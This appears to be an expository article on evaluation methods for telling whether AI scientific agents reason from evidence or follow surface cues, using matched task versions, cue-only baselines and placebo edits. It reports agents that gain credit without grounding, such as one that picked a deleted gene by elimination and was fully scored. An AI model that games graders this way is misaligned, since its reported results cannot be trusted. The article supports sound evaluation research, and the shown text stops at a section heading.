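# Testing whether AI scientific agents reason or follow cues

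## What separates reasoning from cue-following

A scientific agent is a language model that works on a scientific problem by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Such an agent can reach the right answer because its measurements support it, or because it followed a cue. A cue is a feature of the input that can influence the answer without being evidence for it, such as the wording of the prompt, a variable name, a message from another agent or a visible score. Evidence is information that bears on which answer is correct. Since both routes can end in the same answer, researchers tell them apart by changing one feature of the task, keeping the rest fixed, and checking whether the answer changes. An early and very clear use of this method was an experiment on a horse.

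### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was showing visitors a horse called Hans in a Berlin courtyard, free of charge. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. When asked to add two fifths and a half, he tapped nine and then ten, to give nine tenths. When asked for the factors of 28, he tapped 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28. He also spelled words using a numbered table of letters, gave dates, and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. Several naturalists said they were convinced. Sceptics suspected signals from the owner's hat, his eyes, or the hand in his pocket full of carrots, but careful observers looked for a regular signal and found none.

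In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst describes how he first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. An experimenter held up cards with numerals, sometimes so that only the horse, Hans, could see them. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 tests when the questioner did not. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so neither fatigue nor an unfamiliar set-up could explain the failures. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right. When the experimenters repeated each problem knowing the answer, he got 29 of 31 right.

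Von Osten's circle argued that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer because the horse noticed his ignorance and lost respect for him. The next variation avoided this objection by using only questioners who knew the answer and fitting Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of 56 tests when he could see the questioner, and in two of 35 when he could not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort could not explain the difference. Pfungst counted separately 11 trials in which it was doubtful whether Hans could see the questioner. An earlier series with smaller blinders shows why this mattered. In that series, 39 of 108 trials were doubtful, and Hans got 72% of those right. Anyone who counted them as "not seen" would have concluded that Hans did not need to see anybody, a mistake several observers had made. An experimenter who only partly removes a cue can wrongly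 conclude that the subject does not rely on it.

By then Pfungst had found the signal. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right count the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. The questioners didn't know they were doing this. Pfungst then deliberately gave the signal at the wrong time. When he asked for three plus four and stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results. The blinders had shown that Hans depended on something he could see, and these tests showed that the questioner's movement controlled his answer, even when it made the answer wrong.

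### Where cues enter an agent's work

An AI agent has more places than a horse for a signal to get in. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, describe the usual machinery. A scaffold, meaning the prompts, roles, memory and control code around the model, formats a prompt, passes the model's tool calls to the tools, appends each result to the conversation and repeats until some stopping rule applies. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, write the same loop in symbols:

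τ = (u₁, o₁, …, uₙ, oₙ),  oᵢ = Exec(uᵢ, E),  a = π_θ(x, τ)

Here x is the task, E the data, uᵢ the agent's i-th tool call and oᵢ its result. τ is the full sequence of calls and results, θ the model's trained parameters, π_θ the agent that runs on them and a the final answer. The data can affect the answer only through the results oᵢ. Any other influence on the answer comes from the task text, what the model learned in training, or other material returned with the results.

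Suppose an agent must find out what sets the period of a simulated body oscillating on a spring. The prompt lists the quantities the agent can adjust, and their names are the first source of cues. The names "mass" and "q3" give the agent the same control over the simulator but bring to mind very different knowledge. The prompt may also include a remark about what the laboratory expects to find. When the agent then calls a tool, the tool's name, description and default settings can push it towards one experiment over another.

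The tool output then contains the measured periods, but also column order, log messages, warnings and file names, which are all easy to overlook. While developing their test, Zhang and Li edited some data files, and one agent worked out the edit from a file name stored in the header of a compressed file.

The agent now revises its hypothesis. In a multi-agent system, where model calls with separate roles pass messages to one another, the agent receives the critic's or theorist's opinion at this step, which may be stated very confidently but include no measurements. If the environment displays a running score, the agent can keep any change that raised it, whether or not it understands why the score rose. Finally, the agent gives its answer. If the task lists options, the agent can find the right one by eliminating the others.

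### A definition by behaviour

On a given task, an agent reasons from the evidence if its answer stays the same when irrelevant features change and changes correctly when the evidence changes. This working definition relies on behaviour because researchers cannot simply ask an agent whether it reasoned or followed cues.

Zhang and Li call this property evidence grounding and give it an exact form. Let s\*(E) be the answer that the data support, computed by a statistic that the experimenters fix in advance. A null edit T₀ alters the files but leaves s\* where it was, for instance by shuffling rows. A flip T_C alters the evidence so that s\* becomes a different option, c′. Writing a(E) for the agent's answer on data E, the two halves are

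invariance: I = Pr[a(T₀E) = a(E)]

responsiveness: R = Pr[a(T_C E) = c′]

They add a third kind of edit that removes the evidence altogether, after which a good agent changes its answer or states that the data are insufficient to decide. Invariance should be judged against how often answers agree when the same input is rerun, because a language model may answer differently each time. The Claude agents in their study gave matching answers 98% of the time after a null edit and 98% of the time after a plain rerun.

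Neither half is enough alone, as an invented example shows. An agent reads a small table and must name the compound that dissolves faster. In the original version, compound A is in the top row at 8 mg per minute and compound B is below it at 5. The second version only swaps the rows. In the third, the measurements change to 8 for B and 5 for A, and the software has sorted the table with the faster compound, now B, on top.

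| Rule the agent follows | Original (correct: A) | Rows swapped (correct: A) | Evidence reversed (correct: B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answer A | A | A | A |
| Answer whatever is in the top row | A | B | B |
| Compare the two rates | A | A | B |

All three agents answer correctly on the original table. The agent that always answers A has perfect invariance because its answer never changes. The top-row agent responds correctly to the reversed evidence, but only because sorting the table moved its cue along with the data, and it fails when the rows are swapped.

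Even the third agent might only be following the rule "name the compound with the bigger number". That rule would fail on a table of the minutes each compound takes to dissolve, where a bigger number means slower dissolving. A verdict that an agent is reasoning therefore holds only for the changes someone has tested. The definition also places no condition on the agent's internal processes, so it applies equally to people, however much they too match patterns.

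### When following a cue is right

A good agent still uses cues. *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981) describes an experiment in which eight advanced physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics sorted 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them, without pencil and paper. Both groups made about the same number of piles (8.4 on average for the experts, 8.6 for the novices). The novices grouped problems by the objects in them, such as rotating disks or blocks on slopes. The experts grouped problems that are solved with the same law, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law, even when the objects had nothing in common. The experts also took longer, at 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the novices.

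In real textbook problems, surface features and the underlying principle often go together, so sorting them leaves some doubt about which one people are using. For a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems in which the two varied roughly independently. One pair was identical except for the final question. Two other problems mentioned energy but required conservation of momentum, and a novice put both under "Conservation of Energy". A physics professor's sorting differed from the intended principles on one of the 20 problems.

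The samples are small, and the second study reports individual sorters. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, later gave three introductory classes a similar task that included some of the original problems, and they say their findings contrast with the earlier ones. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, they treat sorting by principle as one of several proxies for expertise. So the neat split between novice and expert deserves little weight. The crossed design is still worth keeping because it shows which of two features a solver is following.

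When Chi and colleagues had people circle the words that helped them judge a physics problem's difficulty, the experts' choices were almost always a subset of the novices'. One expert, on reading that a block "is dropped from a height", proposed conservation of energy before she had seen the rest of the problem. She then read on to check for the conditions under which this law applies, which were a definite start and end and no energy lost to friction. A novice given the same problem took F = Mg from the falling block and F = −kx from the spring it lands on, and set the two equal. That gives the compression at which the block would settle, but the problem is to find the maximum compression.

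The expert also started from a surface word, but she used it to choose a hypothesis, which she then checked. An agent can use a variable called "mass" the same way. In the spring example, the name rightly suggests T = 2π√(m/k), which predicts that quadrupling the mass doubles the period, and two simulator runs can test that. An agent that refused to use the name would only waste experiments. The agent goes wrong when it reports the square-root law without checking it, keeps the law after the simulator returns periods that don't fit, or relies on a feature that has no bearing on the answer, like the top row of the table of compounds.

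Eulig (2026), in *Position*, describes a misleading cue that agents did not follow. Coding agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, had to tell muons from electrons by the arrival times of photons in a simulated detector. One version of the prompt included a false claim about which particle sends more of its light early. All five agents given that version computed the early share of light for each particle, found the opposite and rejected the claim. A cue like this can cause an error, but only a comparison can show whether it did.

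Reasoning is harder to distinguish from cue-following when the data contradict something the agent has good reason to believe. A biologist who saw a well-known marker gene expressed in the wrong cell type might suspect an error in the data before doubting the textbook. Zhang and Li grant this, and their measure does not penalise prior knowledge as such. But in 30% of the runs in which they reversed the evidence, the Claude agents kept the original answer, and in most of those runs they never mentioned a conflict. An agent can reasonably distrust a dataset if it says so, but when it keeps its answer without mentioning the conflict, it looks much more like it was never open to revising that answer.

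### Why a final score cannot settle the matter

The three agents in the table of compounds all score full marks on the original version. Zhang and Li argue more generally that, for any run, one can construct two agents that behave identically on that run's data but differently once the evidence is reversed. A grader who sees only that run must give both agents the same mark because the input is the same for both. This is true even if the grader reads the whole trace (the record of reasoning text, tool calls and tool outputs) instead of checking only the answer.

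Their results suggest that the gap is large in practice. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 (a newer Sonnet has since appeared) and answered 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. They were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time without it. The figure fell to 41% when a correct answer counted only if the agent also reacted when the evidence was removed and changed its answer when the evidence was reversed. In one run, the researchers deleted the gene that was the correct answer from the dataset. The agent reported that the gene was missing, chose it anyway as the only option left, and received full credit. The exact percentages rest on only 18 questions from one benchmark, but the deleted-gene example doesn't depend on them.

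A result can also look right when the explanation for it is wrong. In three of Eulig's episodes, the agents measured the fraction of photons that arrived in the first part of each event's own time range. At 10 metres from the detector, this fraction separated the particles well, at 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper early burst. At 25 metres, both values were 0.51. When the window was fixed at one nanosecond, the same events at 10 metres gave the opposite order, with 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. A grader who checked only the separation at 10 metres would have passed all three episodes.

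Reading an agent's traces helps somewhat in telling reasoning from cue-following. Ríos-García and colleagues examined traces from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B and found that in 68% of them the agent gathered a result and went on without using it, which a score for the final answer would not reveal. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models studied, labeled the traces, and the labels describe only what an agent wrote down. An agent can use a measurement without mentioning it, or mention one that didn't affect its answer.

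## Building matched versions of a task

An experimenter can't tell from a score or a trace alone what an agent's answer depended on, so they need matched versions, which are two or more forms of one task that share a solution and the evidence for it but differ on the surface. Writing a second version is easier than making sure that only the intended feature differs and that the test would detect an effect if there were one.

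As a running example, suppose an agent receives a vial of solution and must report which of silver, lead and copper ions it contains. Researchers already run similar tests. Ríos-García and colleagues built a simulated wet laboratory in which agents add reagents, centrifuge, decant, heat and run flame tests, while software calculates each observation from thermodynamic data. The agent has a limited volume of sample and gets either full marks or none for its list of ions. *ChemDeduce* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models ten rounds of simulated experiments to identify one of 200 substances. Accuracy ranged from 23.8% for Kimi K3 to 67.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (no longer OpenAI's newest model), so a hint could have raised or lowered scores considerably.

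The vial in the example contains silver and copper, and the copper makes it blue. When the agent adds dilute hydrochloric acid, a white solid forms, which could be silver chloride or lead chloride. The agent can centrifuge the mixture, pour off the blue liquid and heat the solid in water, which dissolves lead chloride but not silver chloride. It can then check with ammonia, which dissolves silver chloride but leaves the lead compound behind. The agent can identify the silver from these tests without any hints.

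### What has to stay the same

The versions must share the solution, the obtainable evidence, the tools, the budget and the scoring. The evidence an agent actually obtains may differ, because an agent that reads a misleading label may skip the heating step and so see less evidence. The experimenter wants to measure this effect of the label. But any agent that does heat the solid must get the same result in every version.

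This is harder to guarantee when a language model helps to run the laboratory, as in ChemDeduce. Cai and colleagues tried three models in that role, and the accuracy of the agents under test varied by up to five points, though their ranking stayed the same. A comparison of versions therefore needs the same simulator throughout. If the model inside the simulator can read the sample's label, the label may also change the evidence. Software that calculates its observations only from the contents of the vial avoids this problem.

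Even an equal budget can skew the comparison between versions. Three of the weaker models in ChemDeduce became more accurate with 20 rounds instead of 10, but gained little more from 30. When the limit is tight, a version that needs an extra round or two, perhaps to look up an unfamiliar reagent, will score lower for a reason unrelated to the cue. Cai and colleagues also clear the model's context and the state of the laboratory between runs. Otherwise, an agent could carry the answer from one version to the next.

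Matched versions also need to supply the same background knowledge. Every version of the ion task includes a sheet that lists how each candidate ion reacts with each reagent. Without the sheet, the agent would have to remember the chemistry, and renaming silver "ion 2" would remove the information needed to solve the problem as well as the familiar name.

### Sorting cues from evidence

The experimenter next checks whether each item the agent will see carries information about what is in the vial. The blue colour does. ChemDeduce gives the substance's appearance at the start, so an agent that uses the colour is using evidence. A sample code such as "AG-07" (Ag is the symbol for silver) would also be informative if the laboratory labelled its samples honestly. The code becomes a cue in the strict sense when the experimenter assigns codes by coin toss. An agent that doesn't know about the coin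 toss may still use the code as a first guess, as with the variable called "mass", but it should not give that guess as its answer when it could still run a decisive test.

Possible cues in the prompt include the sample code, the order of the ions and any remark about where the sample came from. Tool descriptions can also contain cues. Ríos-García and colleagues wrote theirs at three levels of detail, separately from the task prompt, so that they could change each independently. The most detailed description of their tool for searching a database of NMR spectra includes a sample result for benzene. This is a problem only if the unknown compound is benzene or something close to it. The level of detail accounted for only 0.1% of the variation in success that their statistical model explained, so it would not be the first thing to test. The other possible cues are file names and log lines in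 tool outputs, messages from other agents, a visible score and the list of permitted answers.

### A solver that sees only the cues

Before running any agent, the experimenter should measure a cue-only baseline, which is the score of a solver that sees the cues but not the evidence. In the ion task, this solver would get the prompt, the sample code and the tool descriptions, but no access to the vial. If it names the right ions more often than a solver that always gives the most common answer, something outside the vial predicts its contents.

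The idea became well known in 2018 through work on natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A model shouldn't be able to do this without the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it correctly labelled about 67% of one large dataset (SNLI) and 53% of another (MultiNLI). Crowd workers had been given a premise and asked to write one hypothesis for each label, and negation and vague wording tended to go with particular labels.

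Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the same thing on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model clearly beat the most common answer on six of them. On SNLI it scored 69.0% against 34.3%, and on one dataset it beat the best published result for models that read both sentences. On four datasets it learned nothing beyond the most common label. To find the words responsible, they calculated for each word w and label l

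p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

which is the share of sentences containing the word that carry the label. The same count works for an agent benchmark. If 90% of the prompts that mention a battery plant belong to vials with lead in them, the experimenter has found a cue. Poliak and colleagues note that success without the premise may also come from ordinary knowledge of the world, which is more defensible than exploiting an accident of how people wrote the data.

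### *Clever Materials*

In *Clever Materials*, Jablonka (2026) applied this kind of check to materials science, where the suspected cue doesn't appear in the input. Research groups specialise, so a material's composition can reveal who made it, which may in turn predict how well it performs. For each of five tasks, Jablonka trained a direct model to predict a property from chemical descriptors, and another model to predict the source paper's authors, journal and year of publication from the same descriptors. A proxy model then predicted the property from only those predicted publication details. All the models used the same learning method with default settings and the same ten-way splits into training and test data.

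The model could infer publication details from the chemistry to some extent. For a set of light-emitting molecules, it identified authors among the 1,000 most prolific with 55% accuracy. In one dataset of metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals, it predicted the publication year with an average error of around two years. How much these inferred details helped predict the property itself varied widely.

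| Task | Materials in dataset | How the proxy model did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is a perovskite solar cell in the top 10% for efficiency? | 4,753 | Accuracy 0.900, direct model 0.899 |
| Is a metal-organic framework in the top 10% for heat stability? | 3,131 | Accuracy 0.901, direct model 0.923 |
| Does a metal-organic framework survive removal of its solvent? | 2,179 | Accuracy 0.655, above the simple baseline but below the direct model |
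| At what wavelength does a molecule emit most light? | 2,119 | Error between the direct model's and that of always guessing the mean |
| What is the capacity of a battery material? | 33,701 | No better than always guessing the mean |

The two closest matches are less impressive than they look, because about 90% of materials fall outside the top 10%, and a model that always answered "no" would score about 0.90. Jablonka's simplest baseline guesses "yes" at random 10% of the time, which should be right in about 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. A model can beat that baseline without learning anything about chemistry or authors. Jablonka warns that the effect depends on the metric, and that for heat stability it shrinks or disappears under other metrics or when the model must predict a continuous value. The solvent result is firmer, because the proxy beat simple baselines on every metric tried.

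The proxy model may also have used chemistry indirectly, because it worked from authors predicted from the chemistry, and a predicted author may be just a rough summary of the composition. For the light-emitting molecules, the true publication details worked about as well as the predicted ones, which counts against this explanation in that dataset. The study is therefore good evidence that publication details can partly stand in for chemistry, but weaker evidence that they can replace it. The practical lesson for an agent test is to balance the answers, with as many silver vials as lead ones, so that always guessing the same metal scores no better than chance.

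### What the baseline cannot show

A high cue-only score means that an agent could succeed by following the cue, not that any agent does. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark in which a language model reads the record of another agent's run and names the step where it went wrong. The benchmark's makers had inserted the errors, and in one set of 311 runs the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped right after the inserted error. The rule "name the last step that has any reasoning" was therefore correct 99.7% of the time.

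The judges didn't use it. These were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which all now have successors, and they scored between 56% and 59%. Xu and Gao then added a stock sentence to every later step, so the reasoning appeared to continue to the end. Of 536 correct answers at the old stopping point, one moved to the new stopping point.

A cue-only score near chance doesn't prove that a task is free of usable cues either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes datasets with the label hidden in two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. In the strictest version, neither sentence alone helped predict the label, but a model that saw both could get every answer right from the code words. In the ion task, the sample code and the rack number might each be uninformative alone but identify the metal together. A baseline that sees all the cues together would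 detect this, but it would miss a cue that only works in combination with the measurements.

### Writing the versions

Once the experimenter has chosen a cue, the input splits into the task content x and the cue a. The cue effect is the difference it makes to how often the agent takes some decision d:

cue effect = P(d | x, a) − P(d | x)

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this measure to a model's decision to call a tool. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and now old model, on a mix of factual and maths questions, placing a tag that resembled a web-index reference before every factual question and no maths question. They then gave it school maths problems, which don't require a web search. The model searched on 40.1% of problems with the tag and 0.9% without it, a cue effect of 39.2 points. Before this training, the tag made almost no difference.

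In all four basic versions of the ion task, the vial contains copper and silver. Each version also includes the reaction sheet, with its names changed wherever the prompt's names change.

| Version | How the prompt refers to the sample | Names of ions and reagents | What the version is for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | "the sample" | Real names | Gives the rate of each answer without the cue |
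| Renamed | "the sample" | Ion 1 to ion 3, reagent R1 to R5 | Shows whether the answer depends on familiar names |
| Misleading | "sample PB-07" | Real names | Shows whether the code draws answers towards lead (Pb) |
| Placebo | "sample QX-07" | Real names | Shows how much any code at all changes the answers |

The edit has to change the cue everywhere it occurs. If the prompt uses PB-07 and the centrifuge log still has AG-07, the agent may react to the contradiction instead of the code. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which tests language models as judges of answers based on documents, deals with a similar problem by having a model rewrite every passage that states or implies the changed value and remove any context that would reveal the old one. Each rewritten item must pass five checks before it enters the main analysis. It also helps to change one kind of cue at a time and keep the wording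 around it identical, as *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) does with its labels for the supposed source of a text.

### Crossing the cue with the evidence

If the only test were a silver vial with a misleading code, an agent that habitually answers "silver" would appear to be reasoning carefully about the chemistry. So the experimenter prepares a second vial, containing copper and lead, and puts each code on each vial. Every correct answer includes copper, so the table lists only the other metal.

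| | Vial contains silver | Vial contains lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code AG-07 | Reasoner: silver. Cue-follower: silver | Reasoner: lead. Cue-follower: silver |
| Code PB-07 | Reasoner: silver. Cue-follower: lead | Reasoner: lead. Cue-follower: lead |

Running only the two cells where the code and the vial disagree would separate a reasoner from a cue-follower, but not from an agent that has learned to distrust hints and always reports the metal that the code doesn't name. That agent would be right in both cells without testing the vial, and wrong in the two cells where the code and the vial agree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how well models explain their own behaviour, avoids this problem by aiming each cue at a randomly chosen option, which may be the correct one. It samples the model ten times with the cue and ten times without.

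Real agents will mostly fall between the two types. Suppose an agent given the silver vial reports lead instead of silver 5% of the time with the silver code and 30% of the time with the lead code. Given the lead vial, it reports lead 80% of the time with the silver code and 95% with the lead code. Switching the code raises the rate by 25 points on the silver vial and 15 on the lead vial, an average of 20. Switching the vial raises it by 75 points with the silver code and 65 with the lead code, an average of 70. The agent relies mainly on the evidence, but the code also affects its answers. Its overall accuracy of 85% would not, on its own, show the effect of either.

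The 20 points combine the pull of both codes, because switching from AG-07 to PB-07 removes one hint and adds another:

P(lead | x, PB) − P(lead | x, AG) = [P(lead | x, PB) − P(lead | x)] + [P(lead | x) − P(lead | x, AG)]

An experimenter who wants to know whether one of the codes accounts for most of the effect also needs a version of the task in which neither vial has a code.

### Placebo edits

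An agent may change its answer in response to any edit to the prompt, not just the cue being tested. A placebo edit, which has the same size and kind as the cue but should carry no information, measures this effect. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have since replaced, changed its answer 14.9% of the time. It changed its answer almost as often, 14.1% of the time, when they merely reworded a sentence, so most of the apparent sensitivity to gender may be a response to any edit.

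They then returned to an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on models' treatment decisions. Each comparison had to show a larger effect than a paraphrase that changed about the same fraction of the words, since a heavier paraphrase would have made the test unfairly strict. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, roughly the number expected by chance at an uncorrected 5% threshold. They also tried adding a fixed irrelevant sentence to the start of the prompt, and resampling the unchanged prompt, which measures only the randomness of the model's output.

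Still, equal rates of change don't prove that a cue has no effect. A paraphrase may push answers in all directions while a gender swap pushes them consistently in one, and a count of changed answers treats the two alike. So they also fit a regression that accounts for direction. The cue effect defined above accounts for direction too, since it counts only moves towards the decision that the cue favours. If QX-07 makes an agent switch between silver and lead in both directions, and PB-07 pushes it towards lead, the rate of lead answers will differ between the two codes even when the number of changed answers is the same.

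The placebo should resemble the cue as closely as possible. If the cue is a sample code, the placebo should be a meaningless sample code, because an agent may treat any code as a sign that the sample has a history. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that labels with no relevance to the quality of two answers still shifted the verdicts of most of the older open models tested as judges. A researcher who compared the cue only with an unlabeled version would have mistaken that shift for an effect of the cue.

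### A cue that is known to work

If PB-07 has no effect beyond the placebo, the agent may have ignored the code. The silver vial task may also have been too easy for any hint to change the answer, or the scaffold may have cut the code from the prompt before the model saw it. A positive control, meaning a cue that the experimenter already knows works, helps to rule out these failures of the test. In *Compared to What?*, most of the medical effects disappeared under a method that still detected a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, where researchers expected one. That makes the negative result on the medical questions more credible.

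When no reliable cue is available, the experimenter can train a model to follow one. Xu and Gao effectively did this when they fine-tuned small Qwen models on the runs where the reasoning stopped at the error. These judges scored at least 99.7%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao filled the later steps with plausible reasoning about the task. Two of the untrained judges lost at most 9 points. The stock sentence separated trained and untrained judges much less clearly. An experimenter who had used only that sentence, without a trained judge for comparison, would not have known how insensitive the test was.

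The trained judges depended on the stopping point, but in an unexpected way. When it moved to the last step, at most 8.4% of their answers moved there, and most of their new wrong answers named other steps after the correct one. A cue effect calculated only for the answer that the cue indicates would have missed most of these errors, so accuracy belongs in the results alongside it.

Training a model on a cue doesn't guarantee that the cue will work as a control. In *Spurious Tool Use*, tags that resembled program code raised the rate of web searches by at most 3.5 percentage points, even though the model had seen them with every factual question in training.

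### Checking that every version is solvable

The last check before the real runs is to try a reference solver on every version. It should find the right ions each time with about the same amount of work. For the ion task, the solver can be a script that adds acid, centrifuges, heats the solid and adds ammonia, and never reads the sample code. This check may show that one version is harder than another. Lead chloride is far more soluble than silver chloride, so in a dilute solution the silver will form a solid but the lead may not. The lead vial would then be harder, and the two-by-two comparison would mix that difficulty with the effect of the evidence. Cai and colleagues kept only substances that their simulated laboratory could identify by at least one route, and had three experts with chemistry backgrounds review each one.

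The solver should be independent of the system under test. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (2026) used a language model to remove minor details from patient records, instructing it to leave the deciding facts unchanged. An automatic check then ran the edited records through the classifier used in the main experiments. Such a check risks discarding the cases in which a harmless edit misled the classifier, which are the cases an experimenter is looking for. A script avoids this problem but can't detect confusing wording, so people should review a sample. Xu and Gao's reviewers judged 56 of 60 reworded passages equivalent to the originals and found slight differences in the other four.

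Rerunning the cue-only solver on the finished versions can show whether the edit removed the cue. Xu and Gao reworded the faulty steps to hide a telltale style, and the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 barely changed. But their word-based classifier, which looks at one step at a time, still picked out the faulty step in 273 of 285 runs. Much of the telltale style had survived the rewording, so the models' steady accuracy is only weak evidence that they didn't rely on it.

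## Removing the meaning from names and descriptions

The simplest matched version keeps the hidden law and the data but replaces meaningful words with neutral labels. In the spring task, "mass", "stiffness" and "amplitude" become q1, q2 and q3, the prompt no longer mentions a spring, and the simulator still computes the period as T = 2π√(m/k). An agent that works from measurements can find the law in either version, but one that only recognised a textbook problem no longer has the names to recognise it by. Scores usually fall, sometimes steeply, but the fall is hard to interpret because names also carry knowledge that a good physicist would use.

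### Taking the information away in steps

*PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) contains 97 simulated physics problems built around this idea. For each problem, the agent has up to 100 experiments to find the equation. In each experiment, it chooses values for the input variables and the simulator returns the output. It can also submit a hypothesis and learn how well it fits and whether it is equivalent to the true equation. At level 1, the agent gets the full text of the problem, a description of each variable and the usual symbols. Level 2 replaces the text with "Unknown context". Level 3 also removes the descriptions but keeps symbols such as m and v, and level 4 replaces these with var_1, var_2 and so on.

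| Problems solved | Level 1: everything | Level 2: no problem text | Level 3: symbols only | Level 4: neutral labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 49% | 36% | 31% |
| o4-mini | 63% | 41% | 32% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23% | 21% | 22% | 12% |

Most of the drop for Gemini and o4-mini came before the symbols were renamed. Removing the text lowered o4-mini's score by 21 problems, removing the descriptions lowered it by nine more, and renaming the symbols lowered it by another four, which is few enough to be noise. Claude lost nine problems when the symbols were renamed and almost none before that. Chen and colleagues conclude that Claude was sensitive to the symbols and made little use of richer information. But they capped Claude's output at 5,000 tokens and allowed the other two models 50,000, so Claude may have lacked room to work through the longer problems.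 Newer models have since replaced all three.

At level 1 an agent can in principle derive the answer from the text without running any experiments, so the drop in performance at level 2 partly reflects the loss of a valid way to solve the problem. In one case, light of energy E strikes a mirror of mass m that is already moving near the speed of light, and the agent must find the mirror's new speed. The models solved this only at level 1. At level 2 Gemini chose energies so small for the mass that the speed barely changed, and it kept returning to the hypothesis that the speed didn't change at all. For a one-kilogram mirror, the effect becomes obvious only at around 10¹⁶ joules. Gemini still had the descriptions of the variables and could have worked out that it needed extreme values, whereas an agent with only neutral labels would have no reason to try them.

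The agents compensated for missing information by running more experiments. On the problems each solved, Gemini's average rose from 10.6 experiments at level 1 to 20.6 at level 4, and o4-mini's rose from 7.2 to 20.1.

On a few problems extra information seemed to hurt, but these cases are less convincing when worked through. One asks for the charge density σ at distance r from the centre of a disc-shaped region:

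σ = 2ε₀E₀a / √(a² − r²)

All the models Chen and colleagues tried on this problem failed at level 3. At level 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it after 14 experiments and Gemini 2.5 Flash after 26. Chen and colleagues suspect that the symbols a and r drew the models towards functions of the ratio a/r, but the correct answer is also such a function, since a/√(a² − r²) = 1/√(1 − (r/a)²). Pro and Flash probably went wrong because they measured too few ratios. Flash's wrong formula matches the true law exactly when r/a is 1/4 or 1/2, and Pro's matches it at 1/3 and 1/2. The symbols may have encouraged this, but the example doesn't show that they did.

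In another problem, Flash and o4-mini succeeded only at levels 3 and 4. To show how the context interfered, Chen and colleagues give Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, which had a leading coefficient of 3 at level 1 and 3.0072 at level 2. The true coefficient is 4√(13/23), which is 3.0072 to four decimal places, so the level 2 answer was numerically right. If it failed, it was because it didn't give the constant in exact form.

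### Separating names from context

PhysGym removes information in a fixed order, so it can't show what symbols add when the agent also knows what they stand for. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues, 2026) can show this because it uses a crossed design. It tested seven models on 26 equations from science, such as c = m/(MV) for concentration. The agent set the variables, observed the output and proposed an equation. The study labelled the variables either with A, B and C or with their usual abbreviations, and the prompt either did or didn't give their full names.

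| Equations found | A, B, C only | Abbreviations only | A, B, C with full names | Abbreviations with full names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-8B | 8% | 0% | 8% | 15% |
| Vicuna-13B | 8% | 31% | 23% | 69% |
| Qwen-14B | 31% | 65% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemma-27B | 23% | 58% | 54% | 77% |
| Qwen-32B | 54% | 77% | 73% | 92% |
| Llama-70B | 38% | 88% | 77% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 85% | 81% | 92% |

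On average, abbreviations alone raised accuracy from 31% to 58%, full names alone to 52%, and the two together to 78%. The gains roughly add up, so even a single letter helped models that already had the full name. For abbreviations alone, the paper's text gives lower figures than its table for three models (58% for Qwen-14B, 35% for Gemma-27B and 65% for Llama-70B), but these are still higher than the same models' scores with A, B and C. Each equation accounts for almost four percentage points, so small differences mean little. All seven models date from 2023 or 2024.

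Two models found every equation when they had both kinds of name. These formulas are so familiar that a model might produce the answer before taking a measurement, and only a run without data would show how often that happens. Neutral labels may not remove all familiarity either. Without data, GPT-4o found 58% of the scientific equations labelled A, B and C, but only 22% of 174 artificial equations labelled the same way. The scientific equations may have been simpler, or their form may have been easier to guess.

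### Reciting known equations

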